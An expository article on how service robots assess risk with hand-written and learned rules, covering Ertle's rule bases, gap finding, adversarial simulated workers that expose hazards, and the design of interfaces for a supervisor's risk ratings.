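# Learning robot risk-assessment rules from a human supervisor's ratings

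## How a robot judges risk by rules, and why the rules are never complete

A service robot does useful work for people outside a factory, such as clearing a table, fetching medicine or cleaning a floor. Industrial robots traditionally stood behind safety cages that kept workers out of reach, but a household robot has to share the room with people. It also handles their belongings, which can be dangerous even when the robot moves slowly and touches nobody. For example, a plastic bowl set down on a hot cooking plate may start a fire. Engineers can guard against such dangers with risk rules, which are if-then statements that give a risk value to any situation meeting their condition. These rules and the facts about objects that they refer to make up the robot's rule base.

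Engineers write such rules for the situations they can foresee, but a household robot will eventually encounter others. In 2009, Voos and Ertle suggested a way to fill these gaps in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*. A human supervisor would watch the robot in simulations or experimental runs and rate how risky situations are, and the robot would learn from those ratings. The paper mentions this idea briefly as future work and reports no test of it.

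### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a flammable liquid near a hot plate. The doctoral dissertation *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) takes from safety engineering the idea that every hazard has three components: a source of danger (usually some form of energy), a trigger and a target. An accident needs all three, so removing any one eliminates the hazard. The cage around a factory robot removes the target, and a limit on speed or force removes the energy. In the case of the bowl on the stove, the energy comes from the cooking plate and the robot supplies only the trigger. Ertle classed such cases separately and found that neither the research of the time nor the relevant safety standards dealt with them.

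Severity measures how bad the harm would be, and probability how likely it is. Both run from 0 to 1 here, with severity 1 standing for the worst accident under consideration. Risk is their product:

risk = severity × probability

A minor burn (severity 0.1) that is certain to happen and a death (severity 1) with a probability of one in ten both have a risk of 0.1, though few people would call them equally bad. The product of probability and severity doesn't show this difference, which is a reason to record both factors, as Ertle does for each accident scenario.

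### Assessing risk while the robot runs

The usual way to make a machine safe is to identify its hazards during design and build a barrier against each one. Ertle describes an early software barrier from 1991, the "safety bag" for a railway yard. One program proposed routes for the wagons, and another checked each route against the station's safety regulations and vetoed the dangerous ones. Such a barrier sorts situations into safe and unsafe.

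Wardziński's *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* (2008) proposed a different control system for vehicles, which estimates the risk of the current situation and of foreseen ones and plans the vehicle's movement accordingly. He discussed it for two simulated scenarios. His companion chapter, *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008), compares two approaches. The first uses barriers against hazards that engineers have identified in advance. In the second, called dynamic risk assessment, the system examines the risk of its possible actions and selects the safest.

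The reason to use graded risk values is that hazards can coincide. Imagine a robot carrying a pan of hot oil, with a child in front of it and a wet floor behind. A yes-or-no barrier classes both directions as unsafe, and standing still with the oil may be unsafe too. The robot is then stuck, because the barrier doesn't rank bad options. Graded risk values let the robot rank them, but they require much more than a barrier does, because somebody has to supply the numbers and the robot has to predict what its actions will lead to. Ertle noted that Wardziński did not work out either part in detail, and set out to build both.

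### From sensors to the planner

In Ertle's design, an object recognition module takes data from cameras and other sensors and outputs a list of objects, each with a name, a position, a size and a confidence. The software looks up each name in a table of attributes, so "coffee cup" yields "graspable", "liquid container" and "hot liquid". The risk assessor, which applies the rule base, then searches for rules whose conditions match these attributes and computes a risk value from each. It can do the same for situations the robot has only predicted. The planner receives these values and chooses the robot's actions.

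Errors at the start of the chain carry through to the end. In one of Ertle's simulations, the robot held an object that was 90% likely to be a metal watering can, 7% likely to be a plastic one and 2% likely to be a petrol can. The remaining 1% covered any object not in the table, which a special rule treated as lethal. Ertle entered these confidences by hand instead of using a real recognition module, and he assumed throughout that recognition would be good and fast enough.

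*Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects* (Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, 2010) shows how a planner can use risk values in a small arcade game. A figure on a grid must reach an exit without entering an acid field or meeting a monster. The only rule gives those positions a risk of 1. The software then spreads the risk to neighbouring positions by calculating how likely random moves are to end in death. If one of three possible moves leads into acid, the position gets 33%, and a position one step further back, also with three moves, gets about 11%. The planner scores each step as 1 plus the risk in per cent and looks for the route with the lowest total. The shortest route ran beside the acid. In a test without the monster, with risk calculated two moves ahead, the planner chose a nine-step detour with a total of about 37, of which 28 was risk.

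The same arithmetic can weigh danger against reward. With the monster back in the game, fetching an emerald on the way raised the cost of the best plan from 22 to 111, so Ertle calculated that the emerald would have to be worth at least 89 points to justify the detour.

### A crisp rule and a fuzzy rule

The condition of a crisp rule either holds or fails. One from Ertle's household simulator covers the danger of scalding somebody:

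IF held object = hot liquid AND nearby object = human
THEN risk = 0.1 × f(distance) × g(speed)

The 0.1 is the severity, and the product of the other two factors is the probability. In the simulator's own units, f falls linearly from 1 at distance 20 to 0 at distance 70, while g rises from 0 at speed 0.3 to 1 at speed 2. At distance 45 and speed 2, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. The output is graded even though the condition is either met or not, so graded risk does not by itself require fuzzy rules.

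A fuzzy rule is one whose condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1, which allows several rules to apply at once. Voos and Ertle chose this form because a true probability for every situation would take an enormous number of experiments, whereas people assess danger in words. Nobody computes a number before deciding to keep a hand off a stove. One of their rules reads:

IF Distance = SMALL AND Conf(Obj Person) = HIGH
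THEN R_phy = LARGE

Here Conf is the confidence that the detected object is a person, and R_phy is the physical risk from bodily contact and movement. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a distance of 1.1 metres counts as SMALL to degree 0.6, and a recognition confidence of 82% counts as HIGH to degree 0.8. A common convention for AND takes the lower of the two, so the rule applies to degree 0.6. Suppose a companion rule, which gives a distant person a SMALL risk, applies to degree 0.4. If LARGE stands for 0.75 and SMALL for 0.25, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. As the person comes nearer, the result moves smoothly towards LARGE.

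The result lies on the same scale from 0 to 1 as a product of severity and probability, but it is an expert's verbal judgement turned into a number. Nobody has measured how often harm follows.

Voos and Ertle also rated deliberative risk, their term for risk that comes from the robot's decisions. A robot that gently hands over the wrong medicine has low physical risk and high deliberative risk. The researchers tested both ratings on a wheeled research robot with an arm. As the robot approached a person, the physical risk rose and the controller cut its speed. The robot then received the goal of delivering medicine in a yellow box. Poor light at first made the box's colour uncertain, and the deliberative risk fell as the light improved. This one scenario, with hand-written rules, is evidence that the chain works from end to end, but it doesn't show whether the risk values were right.

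### Reinforcement learning

Voos and Ertle had reinforcement learning in mind for extending the rules. In this method, the learner acts without being told the correct answer, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward in the long run.

A state is the situation as the robot's software represents it, for instance "holding a full cup, person two metres ahead". An action is something the robot can do there, such as driving on or waiting. The reward might be +1 for a delivered cup and −100 for a scalded person. A policy is the robot's way of choosing an action in each state. Because an action can pay off or go wrong much later, the learner estimates a value for each state, or for each action in a state: the total reward to expect from there on if the robot follows a certain policy. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,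 the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. If the scalding happens on the third action, a discount factor of 0.9 makes it count as −81 now, and a factor of 0.5 makes it count as only −25. A low discount factor produces a short-sighted robot.

The learner must also explore, trying actions whose results it does not know, or it will stick with the first acceptable behavior it finds. A common scheme takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one in, say, 5% of cases. A random action is harmless in a game, but near a hot stove it can cause an accident. Ertle calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma because a robot that starts with no knowledge has to experience dangerous situations before it can learn to avoid them.

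### Two things a robot could learn

Suppose a supervisor rates the risk at 0.8 while the robot carries hot coffee past a child. Software can treat that rating as the value the risk assessor should have produced, and put the correction into a rule about hot liquids and people. The planner itself doesn't change, but it chooses differently next time because it receives a different risk value.

Software can also use the number to change the robot's behaviour directly, by treating it as a penalty. The robot gets a reward of −0.8 for driving on, so its policy shifts towards waiting or taking another route. It may end up keeping the same distance from the child with either method. But behaviour learning leaves no rule about hot liquids in the system, so an engineer can't look up why the robot waits, and a robot that has learned to carry coffee carefully may still be careless with soup. Separate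 risk values also let the planner accept a danger when the benefit is large enough, as with the emerald. This is harder after behaviour learning, because the penalty has been absorbed into the policy and is hard to separate out and weigh.

Risk is easy to confuse with value in reinforcement learning because, if the only rewards are penalties for accidents, the value of a state is a forecast of harm. But the forecast applies only to one particular policy. A robot that never slips will learn that the edge of a staircase is a good place to be, but a risk rule should still rate the edge as dangerous.

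Ertle's dissertation covers learning both behaviour and risk assessment. He ran reinforcement-learning algorithms on a cliff-walking task to study behaviour, and separately used human demonstrations to obtain a risk model for the assessor. In 2009, Voos and Ertle proposed reinforcement learning for the assessor, but they did not specify what would serve as action or reward. A rating that gives the right risk value for a situation is close to a correct answer, which reinforcement learning does without, so we can infer little from the name about how such a system would work.

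### Why the rule base stays incomplete

A gap is a hazardous situation for which the rule base gives no risk value, or one that is far too low. Ertle and colleagues argue that gaps are unavoidable in open environments, where people and things turn up that no designer has listed. Robots need autonomy because their designers cannot foresee every situation. If the designers could, they could prescribe the right behaviour for each one, and an autonomous robot would be unnecessary.

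Designers who cannot foresee every situation might still foresee the hazards, since one general rule covers many situations. "Keep plastic away from heat" applies even to bowls that nobody has made yet. Ertle wrote his rules about attributes for this reason. With 200 household objects, there are 19,900 pairs, too many for anyone to write a rule for each.

General rules still depend on information from the rest of the system. If a bottle of solvent lacks the attribute "flammable" in the object table, it will trigger no fire rule, however well written the rule is. The assessor also cannot rate a hazard that no sensor detects. Ertle and colleagues describe a robot without a temperature sensor that drives too close to a fireplace and catches fire. Every component works and the robot meets its specification, but the specification does not cover fireplaces.

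The rule that treats unknown objects as lethal works for objects the robot fails to recognise, but it doesn't help with the solvent, which the robot does recognise. It also causes false alarms, harmless situations that the assessor rates as unacceptable. A robot that avoids every unfamiliar toy is of little use, and its owners will want the rule relaxed. Relaxing it brings back missed hazards, dangerous situations that the assessor rates as acceptable. Ertle and colleagues conclude that if complete safety knowledge is impossible, evidence that a robot is safe can only come from experience with it.

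### Updating, learning and three choices

Ertle names two ways to add missing knowledge once a robot is in use, and allows for a mixture. With updates, engineers write new rules, check them and release them to the robots, so every newly discovered gap remains until the manufacturer fixes it. With learning, the robot integrates the new knowledge itself, which is faster, but no engineer checks for bad rules first. Ertle's work with demonstrations combines the two. The robot's software learns a risk model, which goes through another examination before the assessor uses it.

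Anyone who lets a robot learn risk rules has to decide when and where it learns and who teaches it. Ertle considers demonstrations both during development and during operation. Voos and Ertle mention simulations and experimental runs, but do not state whether their supervisor is a safety engineer or the kitchen's owner. An engineer knows which attributes the rules can refer to, while the owner knows details of the household, such as that a grandchild visits on Sundays and that the left-hand hotplate stays hot for an hour.

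The choice of place is the hardest of the three, because a simulation contains only the objects and effects that somebody thought to program. If the same people write the rules and build the simulated kitchen, whatever they forget in one is likely to be missing from the other, and the supervisor will never get to rate it. A laboratory is better because real solvent burns whether or not anyone has listed it as flammable, but someone still has to bring the solvent in. In a real home, the forgotten hazards are already present, but so are people who could be hurt.

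## Writing the first rules and finding what they miss

A supervisor can only correct a rule base that already exists, and Ertle argued that engineers should write the first one by hand. A manufacturer has to declare that its robot meets the relevant safety standards, and usually backs this up with documents on how it dealt with each hazard. Rules that people can read suit this purpose better than what a robot has learned. The robot also needs protection from the moment its owner switches it on.

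### From pairs of objects to rules

Ertle's procedure starts with a table. The columns list the objects the robot may pick up, and the rows list everything that may be around the robot, including people and animals. Each cell stands for a pair, such as a salad bowl in the gripper and a kitchen stove nearby. The engineers put a cross in every cell and delete a cross only if they can find no dangerous interaction, so a pair that nobody has considered stays marked as a hazard. If the table gets too large, they can group the objects into categories.

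The engineers then describe what could go wrong with each remaining pair. A plastic salad bowl on a hot plate can give off toxic vapour or catch fire. Ertle treats these as two hazards because they arise under different conditions. The engineers also describe the cause in terms of attributes, in this case plastic too close to a strong heat source.

The engineers make a rough estimate of each hazard's risk to decide which hazards need a rule. They choose a likelihood level from 1 ("almost incredible") to 16 (more than 85% likely) and a consequence level from 1 (negligible) to 1,000 (deaths), then multiply the two. Ertle rated toxic vapour at 8 × 100 = 800 and a house fire at 4 × 1,000 = 4,000. In the scheme he used, a result above 100 is undesirable and one above 1,000 is unacceptable, so he concluded that both hazards needed a countermeasure. These numbers are used only to set priorities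 and are unrelated to the 0-to-1 scale the robot uses later.

For each hazard that needs one, the engineers write what Ertle calls a Safety Principle, a risk rule whose condition names two objects or attributes, with one function for the severity and another for the probability. The functions can use anything the robot can measure, and Ertle scored the possible inputs for reliability, for how well they capture the hazard and for the effort of providing them. For plastic near heat, the best option used only the distance and assumed that every stove is hot. It scored 14 points, while an option that included the state of the stove and a temperature sensor scored 5. The simple version causes many false alarms, but Ertle accepted them because somebody may switch the stove on after the robot has put the bowl down.

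Experts can supply the numbers in the functions. Ertle suggests asking them how many times in 1,000 trials a fire would break out if a plastic object lay at a certain distance from a hot plate, with wooden kitchen units and other objects nearby. He didn't always consult experts himself, and he describes the values chosen for one of his simulations as unrealistic.

A table of pairs has no cell for a hazard that requires three things together, such as a damaged cable, a wet floor and a barefoot child, and no row for an object that nobody listed. Starting with a cross in every cell protects against carelessness, but not against these omissions.

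### Six rules on a small robot

Ertle tried out a set of Safety Principles on a small wheeled robot, which moved on a floor divided into 15 by 10 squares. Boxes with printed markers stood for household objects, and an overhead camera read the markers. To make the robot "carry" something, the experimenter put a box on top of it. The rule base had six rules, in which d is the distance in squares:

| The robot carries | Nearby | Severity | Probability |
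|---|---|---|---|
| anything or nothing | an obstacle | 0.02 | 1 − 0.25d |
| a hot liquid | a person | 0.1 | 1.2 − 0.2d |
| something plastic | extreme heat | 0.15 | 1 − 0.167d |
| a liquid | high voltage | 0.6 | 1.2 − 0.2d |
| something flammable | extreme heat | 0.7 | 1.143 − 0.143d |
| a deadly object | a person | 1 | 1 − 0.02d |

About once a second, the software predicted the situations the robot could reach, rated their risk and planned a route. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, the risk counted as a further penalty, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 2. The route could not include any situation with a risk of 0.1 or more.

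When the robot carries a bowl of hot coffee one square from a person, the second rule gives a risk of 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.1, which is intolerable. At two squares, the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The software adds the risks from all the rules that apply. A person also counts as an obstacle, so the first rule adds 0.015 at one square and 0.01 at two, bringing the totals to 0.115 and 0.09. The robot may therefore pass two squares away from the person, but no closer.

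The limit of 0.1 also means that if an engineer gives a rule a severity below 0.1, the rule can never stop the robot on its own. The collision rule reaches at most 0.02, so it can only make the planner take a slightly longer route.

In the tests, the robot drove straight to its goal when nothing was in the way and kept some distance when a person stood there. When it carried coffee, a person and a power plug could together leave it without a safe route, but it found one after the experimenter moved the boxes. When it carried a gun, every position was off limits as long as a person was present, because the gun's risk is still 0.64 at 18 squares, the greatest distance on this floor. The software then chose the least dangerous move available and drove the robot into the far corner. The robot had no command for putting the gun down, which would have been better.

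### The missing solvent rule

One of the boxes stood for a bottle of cleaning solvent, which the object table lists as flammable, liquid, toxic and an obstacle. The robot keeps it away from the cooking plate because it is flammable, and away from the power plug because it is liquid. But no rule uses the "toxic" property, so when the robot carries the solvent right past a person, only the collision rule applies, and the total risk is 0.015. Ertle notes that the robot could pass close by because he had not modelled any danger between the solvent and people.

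His earlier household simulator has the opposite fault from the robot's rule base, which contains the relevant fact but no rule that uses it. One of the simulator's sixteen rules covers chemicals near people, with a severity of 0.6 and a probability of 1 at close range. However, none of the eleven entries in the object table has the attribute "chemical", so the rule can never apply. Even the petrol can is listed only as a graspable plastic container with a flammable liquid.

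Copying the missing rule from one system to the other would not be enough. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a solvent rule with the simulator's severity of 0.6 and the distance function from the coffee rule. Five squares from a person, the risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is still intolerable. Since the floor is only ten squares wide, a person standing in the middle would block the robot completely. That is far too strict for a closed bottle, though it may be right for an open bucket near a toddler, and the object table doesn't distinguish between the two. The supervisor's ratings can be used to find a better number.

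### Rules from standards and from simulated data

Engineers can take some of their numbers from safety standards instead of estimating them, for example from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) summarises the specification, which limits the force and pressure of a collision for each region of the body and includes a method for estimating the force. A rule could therefore compare the expected force on a person's hand or head with the limit for that region. Such a limit has more support than one engineer's judgement, but it covers only the danger of being hit by the robot, not the dangers from the solvent or the bowl on the stove.

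Ericsson Research used fuzzy rules in automated warehouses where robots and people share the floor. Iucci (2021) describes the system's development in the master's thesis *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*. Rafia Inam and colleagues built the part that identifies and evaluates risks. Ahmad Terra and colleagues then compared several ways of reducing those risks, one based on fuzzy logic and the others on reinforcement learning. Unlike Ertle's rules, these fuzzy rules were used to respond to a risk after another part of the system had assessed it.

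Iucci worked on the reinforcement-learning version. The earlier version tended to slow the robot down all the time, which was safe but inefficient, and its neural network produced choices without explanations. Iucci had to add two explanation methods to find out what the robot had learned, whereas an engineer who suspects that a fuzzy rule is too cautious can read the rule itself.

Simulations can also supply the rules themselves. Hovington, Petit and colleagues (2024) did this in *FLAGRED*, a method that estimates how dangerous the wind is for a drone using only the commands sent to its motors. A motor running close to its upper or lower limit has little room (the "margin") to correct for a gust. The researchers simulated more than 350 flights with average winds of up to 20 metres per second. For each flight, they recorded the average margin, how much it fluctuated and how far the drone's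 tilt deviated from the commanded angle, treating an error of five degrees as critical.

The software turns every flight into a fuzzy rule. In one flight, the average margin was VERY LOW to degree 0.92, its fluctuation was HIGH to degree 1, and the risk calculated from the tilt error was HIGH to degree 0.63. This yields the following rule:

IF margin = VERY LOW AND fluctuation = HIGH
THEN risk = HIGH

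Its confidence is the product of the three degrees, about 0.58. If several flights lead to rules with the same condition, the software keeps the rule with the highest confidence. Here another flight produced a rule with higher confidence, so the final rule gives a VERY HIGH risk with a confidence of 1. This is a questionable way to settle conflicts between safety rules, because the rule from a harmless flight that fits the categories well can replace the rule from a dangerous flight that fits them less well.

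Four levels of margin and three of fluctuation give twelve possible conditions, and the simulated flights produced rules for ten. The other two are LOW and VERY LOW margins that hardly fluctuate. An overloaded drone in calm air might be in this state, with its motors running steadily near their limit, but the researchers report varying only the wind in their simulations. They filled the gap by interpolating from the surrounding values, but part of it lies in a corner of the map, with data on only some sides, so the risk values there are little better than guesses.

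The rules did work in wind. Hovington and colleagues flew a small quadcopter through the air stream of a fan, and in one test the risk estimate rose above 75% as soon as the drone met the first disturbance. They also ran the method on recorded data from a flight in which a gust nearly brought down a much larger drone, and it would have flagged the flight as risky a minute before the gust. We can learn little from either result about the conditions missing from the simulations.

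### Finding gaps in the tables and the logs

An engineer can find some gaps without running the robot. A short program can list every attribute in the object table that no rule uses. For Ertle's small robot, the list would be "toxic" and "moving", and "toxic" is the solvent gap. The program can also list every attribute that a rule uses but no object has. For the simulator, this list would contain only "chemical". The first list will include some harmless entries, since the simulator has no rule about metal and doesn't obviously need one, but an engineer can read through it in minutes.

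The same program can list pairs of objects. Suppose the small robot may carry the solvent, the coffee, the power plug or the gun, and may meet any of the five other objects, including the person and the cooking plate. Apart from the collision rule, which applies to everything, the rule base covers seven of these 20 pairs. The other thirteen include carrying the solvent or the plug near the person. They also include carrying the plug near the coffee or the solvent, because the rule on liquids and high voltage applies only when the robot is carrying the liquid. The simulator had rules for both directions and another for electrical objects near people. An engineer comparing the two tables would probably conclude that the smaller one needs at least three more rules.

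With fuzzy rules, the program has to combine the levels of all the inputs. This was easy for the drone, but five inputs with four levels each make 1,024 combinations. With that many, it helps to run simulations first and look only at the uncovered combinations that occur in them, although this again misses situations that nobody simulated.

All these checks depend on the words already in the tables. If nobody had entered "toxic" for the solvent, no list would have shown that a rule was missing. To find such gaps, the robot has to report what it encounters in use. Ertle proposed that robots record where their knowledge is missing or inconsistent and send reports to a central body, which would examine them and arrange updates.

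Unknown objects are the obvious thing to log, which in Ertle's simulator would mean recording each situation in which part of the recognition confidence falls on no known object. The log should also include names that the recognition module returns but the object table lacks. In one simulated scene, the module identifies a person as "Oma" (German for grandma) with 98% confidence and as "Opa" (grandpa) with 1%. The table lists Oma as human but has no entry for Opa. A robot that correctly recognised the grandfather would therefore find no attributes for him, and the rule about hot drinks near people would not apply.

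A log makes it more likely that somebody will deal with an unlisted hazard before the robot encounters it again, but it does not prevent the first encounter.

### Simulated people who provoke accidents

Human actions are harder to list than objects because people can do many things in many orders. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger therefore used a search algorithm to control a simulated worker and rewarded it for getting the worker into dangerous situations. The worker had 36 possible actions, each combining one of six ways of walking with one of six upper-body postures. Each run consisted of eight 0.2-second actions. Even in those 1.6 seconds, about 2.8 trillion sequences are possible, far too many to simulate.

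The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the sequences it has tried and returns more often to the branches that led to danger. To measure danger, the researchers divided the estimated collision force by the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the body part involved. If the worker was within 1.5 metres of the robot without touching it, they used the force a collision would have, reduced according to the worker's distance. If the worker was farther away, the danger was 0.01. A run that ended without an unsafe collision received a penalty of 1 divided by the danger, so the penalty was 100 if the worker stayed far away but only 2 if the run ended at a danger of 0.5. The smaller penalty for near misses guided the search towards accidents.

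Huck and colleagues tested this in six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw. People who had not worked on the method designed the workplaces, so that the flaws wouldn't be too easy to find. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when the worker stepped on it, but the worker could walk around the mat and reach in from the side. In another, two robots worked next to each other, and stepping into the first robot's zone stopped only that robot, leaving the second within reach. In a third, the speed limit outside the robot's cell was low enough for an empty gripper but too high when the robot held a heavy workpiece. A risk rule that includes speed but not load would have the same flaw.

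The tree search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs. A random search missed it in 7 of 60 and took longer on average in every workplace. The tree search's one failure came from the scoring. It kept returning to a collision that scored well but was too gentle to count as unsafe.

In a second study, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) looked at mistakes in a whole work routine. A worker fetched parts for a robot arm while a driverless vehicle carried the finished ones away. At each of six steps, the worker could walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down or wait. This gives 4,096 possible combinations, but most can't be carried out, because the worker can't put down a part before picking one up. Removing these left 266 sequences, each of which could vary in walking speed and in where the worker placed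 the part.

Their measure, which they call risk, has three cases. It is 0 while the robot moves slowly. If the robot is moving fast but not touching the worker, it is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them, so it rises from nearly 0 towards 1 as they approach each other. On contact, it is 1 plus the ratio of the collision force to the permitted limit. The researchers counted anything above 1.7 as hazardous, which means a collision with more than 70% of the permitted force. Despite its name, the measure covers only how bad the outcome would be if the worker behaved in this way, and leaves out how often workers do.

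The search first simulated sequences at normal speed and placement, starting with those closest to the intended routine, on the assumption that people are more likely to make one mistake than four. It then took the highest-scoring sequences and varied speed and placement to make them worse. With 500 simulation runs, it found 34 hazardous sequences on average, against 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, it did no better than the random search (16.9 against 17.2), probably because only 60% of the runs went to the first phase. That share of 500 runs is enough to try all 266 sequences, but the same share of 300 covers only 180. Still, the hazards it found with 300 runs were closer to the intended routine, averaging 2.6 mistakes against 3.0 for the random search, which makes them more relevant if the assumption about mistakes is right.

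The methods in both studies can show that a workplace is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe, because a search may miss some hazards and can't find any that the simulation doesn't model. Huck and colleagues also warn that a simple model may produce hazards that don't exist in reality. In the first study, they left it to a person to replay each dangerous run and decide whether it was realistic.

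Neither study tested a rule base like Ertle's, but the method could be adapted to one. The search would be for simulated scenes in which the harm is high but the risk assessor outputs a low value. This would work for collisions, because the force limits provide a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the robot's rules. No such limit exists for carrying a bottle of solvent past a child. The search could still produce that scene, but a person would have to judge how dangerous it is.

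## Designing the interface: what the supervisor enters, and when

What the robot can learn from a supervisor's risk rating depends on the form of the rating. Labeling a scene "risky" is enough to reveal a missing rule, for example, but it doesn't supply a number for the new rule.

Most of the evidence on rating formats comes from a related field, where people train simulated robots or game characters by rating how well they perform a task. People may judge danger differently from skill, so these results are only a rough guide to how supervisors should rate risk.

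### Seven possible inputs

| Input | What it tells the software | Effort | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | This moment is intolerable | One press, but constant attention | How bad it is, or why |
| Safe/risky label | Which side of the limit the situation is on | One press per situation | Degrees of risk |
| Level from 1 to 5 | A rough position on the scale | A little more thought | Differences within a level |
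| Number from 0 to 1 | An exact position on the scale | More thought, and hard to keep consistent | Whether severity or probability is high |
| Severity and probability | Both factors of the risk | Two judgements | Several possible harms at once |
| Comparison of two runs | Which run is riskier | Watching both | Whether either run is acceptable |
| Correction of the assessor's estimate | Whether the estimate is wrong, and by how much | One click to agree, more to correct | Whether the supervisor thought before agreeing |

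A comparison provides at most one bit of information, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes. The same is true of a safe/risky label, while a choice among five levels can provide up to 2.3 bits. But if 95% of situations are safe, the average safe/risky label provides only about 0.29 bits, because the answer is nearly always the expected one. This is a reason to choose carefully which situations the supervisor rates.

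Two-button formats are popular because they are easy for people without training, according to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They are also quick to use. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 20 volunteers to judge one- or two-second clips of simulated figures learning to run, swim or do a backflip. The volunteers made about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, since each comparison meant watching two clips. However, they rated each clip only as good or bad, so the result doesn't show how fast people are with five levels or a slider.

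One of the researchers tested scales with two to eight levels by rating a running figure on each. The figure learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that a rater can give each level a clear meaning if there are only a few. Five is therefore a sensible choice, but the evidence comes from one rater and three training runs per scale.

Comparisons have a more serious drawback for risk. If both runs are dangerous, the supervisor can choose the less dangerous one but can't say that both are unacceptable. This information matters because the planner may have the option of not acting. People also make mistakes when they compare runs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts who compared two runs at a time got 12.8% of their answers wrong, and a screen for comparing groups of runs reduced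 this only to 10.8%. Comparisons are still useful for ordering situations that a rater would put on the same level.

Numbers allow finer distinctions, but a supervisor may rate the same scene 0.4 in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon. One remedy is to show earlier ratings for reference. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen displayed four runs that the user had already scored, two with predicted scores similar to the new run's and two that followed a similar path. Users could change old scores and skip runs they found hard to judge. About 300 scores were enough to teach the system to press a button in a simulated task. A supervisor who rates risk should also be able to skip, because a forced guess looks the same as a considered rating in the data.

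### A likely scratch and an unlikely death

Suppose a robot carries a wicker basket past a child, and the supervisor expects a scratch on the arm (severity 0.02, probability 0.9). On another day, the robot carries a bottle of drain cleaner past the child, and the supervisor sees a small chance of death (severity 1, probability 0.018). Both risks are 0.018. (All these numbers are invented.)

A system that stores only the product can't interpret what happens next. If a scratch really had a probability of 0.9 each time the robot passed the child, the chance of 20 harmless passes would be 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. So 20 harmless passes would show that the rating was too high, and the software should lower it. With the drain cleaner, the chance of 20 harmless passes is 0.982²⁰, or about 70%, even if the rating is right. Those passes provide almost no evidence about the danger, and lowering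 the risk because of them would be a serious mistake.

Asking for severity and probability separately solves this problem but takes more effort, and people find small probabilities hard to judge. Ertle asked experts how often an accident would happen in 1,000 trials, which is probably easier to answer than a request for a number like 0.018. For severity, the screen could offer words such as "bruise", "hospital treatment" and "death". The supervisor should also state which harm the two answers refer to, because the drain cleaner could also stain the carpet.

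The spacing of the levels matters too. If five levels divide the scale from 0 to 1 evenly, the lowest level runs from 0 to 0.2. On Ertle's small robot, which has a limit of 0.1, that level would include both the coffee two squares from a person (0.09, allowed) and the coffee one square away (0.115, forbidden), so the supervisor could not correct the decision that matters most. Boundaries at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 would put the two situations on different levels.

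### What the screen has to show

The supervisor needs to see the scene, the objects the robot has recognised, the current risk value and the rules that produced it. In the solvent example on Ertle's robot, the risk value of 0.015 shows that something is wrong, but not what. If the screen also lists the bottle as "flammable, liquid, toxic, obstacle" and shows that only the collision rule applies, the supervisor can see that there is no rule for toxic substances near people. Without this information, she might conclude that the collision rule is too lenient, and the software might then make the robot avoid every obstacle.

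The list of recognised objects prevents another error. Suppose the robot holds a petrol can but the recognition module reports a watering can. The supervisor sees petrol near a stove and enters 0.7, so the software records that watering cans near stoves are dangerous, even though the assessor's rules may have been good. The screen therefore needs a "wrong object" option that the supervisor can choose instead of entering a rating.

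A supervisor in the same room may also notice things the robot can't sense, such as the smell of gas. If she rates the situation as dangerous for that reason, the software will attribute the danger to something it can measure, perhaps the nearest chair. A short text field or a button labeled "the reason isn't on the screen" would let an engineer handle these cases by hand.

### Confirming or correcting an estimate

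*A Prototype Risk Assessment Dashboard for the Construction Industry* (Nishat, Rauzy and Olsson, 2025) describes a screen on which practitioners correct estimates of the risk of falls from roofs, scaffolds, ladders and machinery. The user describes a building site with 20 sliders, for example for the quality of planning or the protection of slab edges. A neural network then estimates the likelihood and severity of an accident, each from 0 to 1, and the screen adds a label: "Low" up to 0.25, "Medium" up to 0.5, "High" up to 0.75 and "Critical" above that. The user either agrees or enters other values. The software logs the site description, its own estimate, the user's answer and the time, and retrains the network once it has enough answers.

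The researchers first trained the network on 1,000 randomly generated sites. Two experts then reviewed 200 scenarios, and later five experts reviewed 100. To report accuracy, the researchers used 20 scenarios, five for each kind of fall. Before retraining, the network tended to underestimate the risk in the more dangerous scenarios. Its estimate for one poorly protected scaffold rose from 0.20 to 0.37 after retraining, compared with an expert rating of 0.48. On average, the difference from the experts' ratings shrank by 56% for ladders, 53% for roofs, 45% for scaffolds and 28% for machinery.

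These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers used the same 20 scenarios before and after retraining. The experts also saw the network's estimate before they answered, which could have anchored them, meaning that they shifted their own judgement towards the number they had just seen. An expert who would have said 0.6 might see 0.2 and enter 0.4, making the network appear more accurate than it is. The study measured success by how little the network and expert differed, and that difference would shrink whether the network learned from the experts or the experts drifted towards the network. Nishat and colleagues did not test for anchoring.

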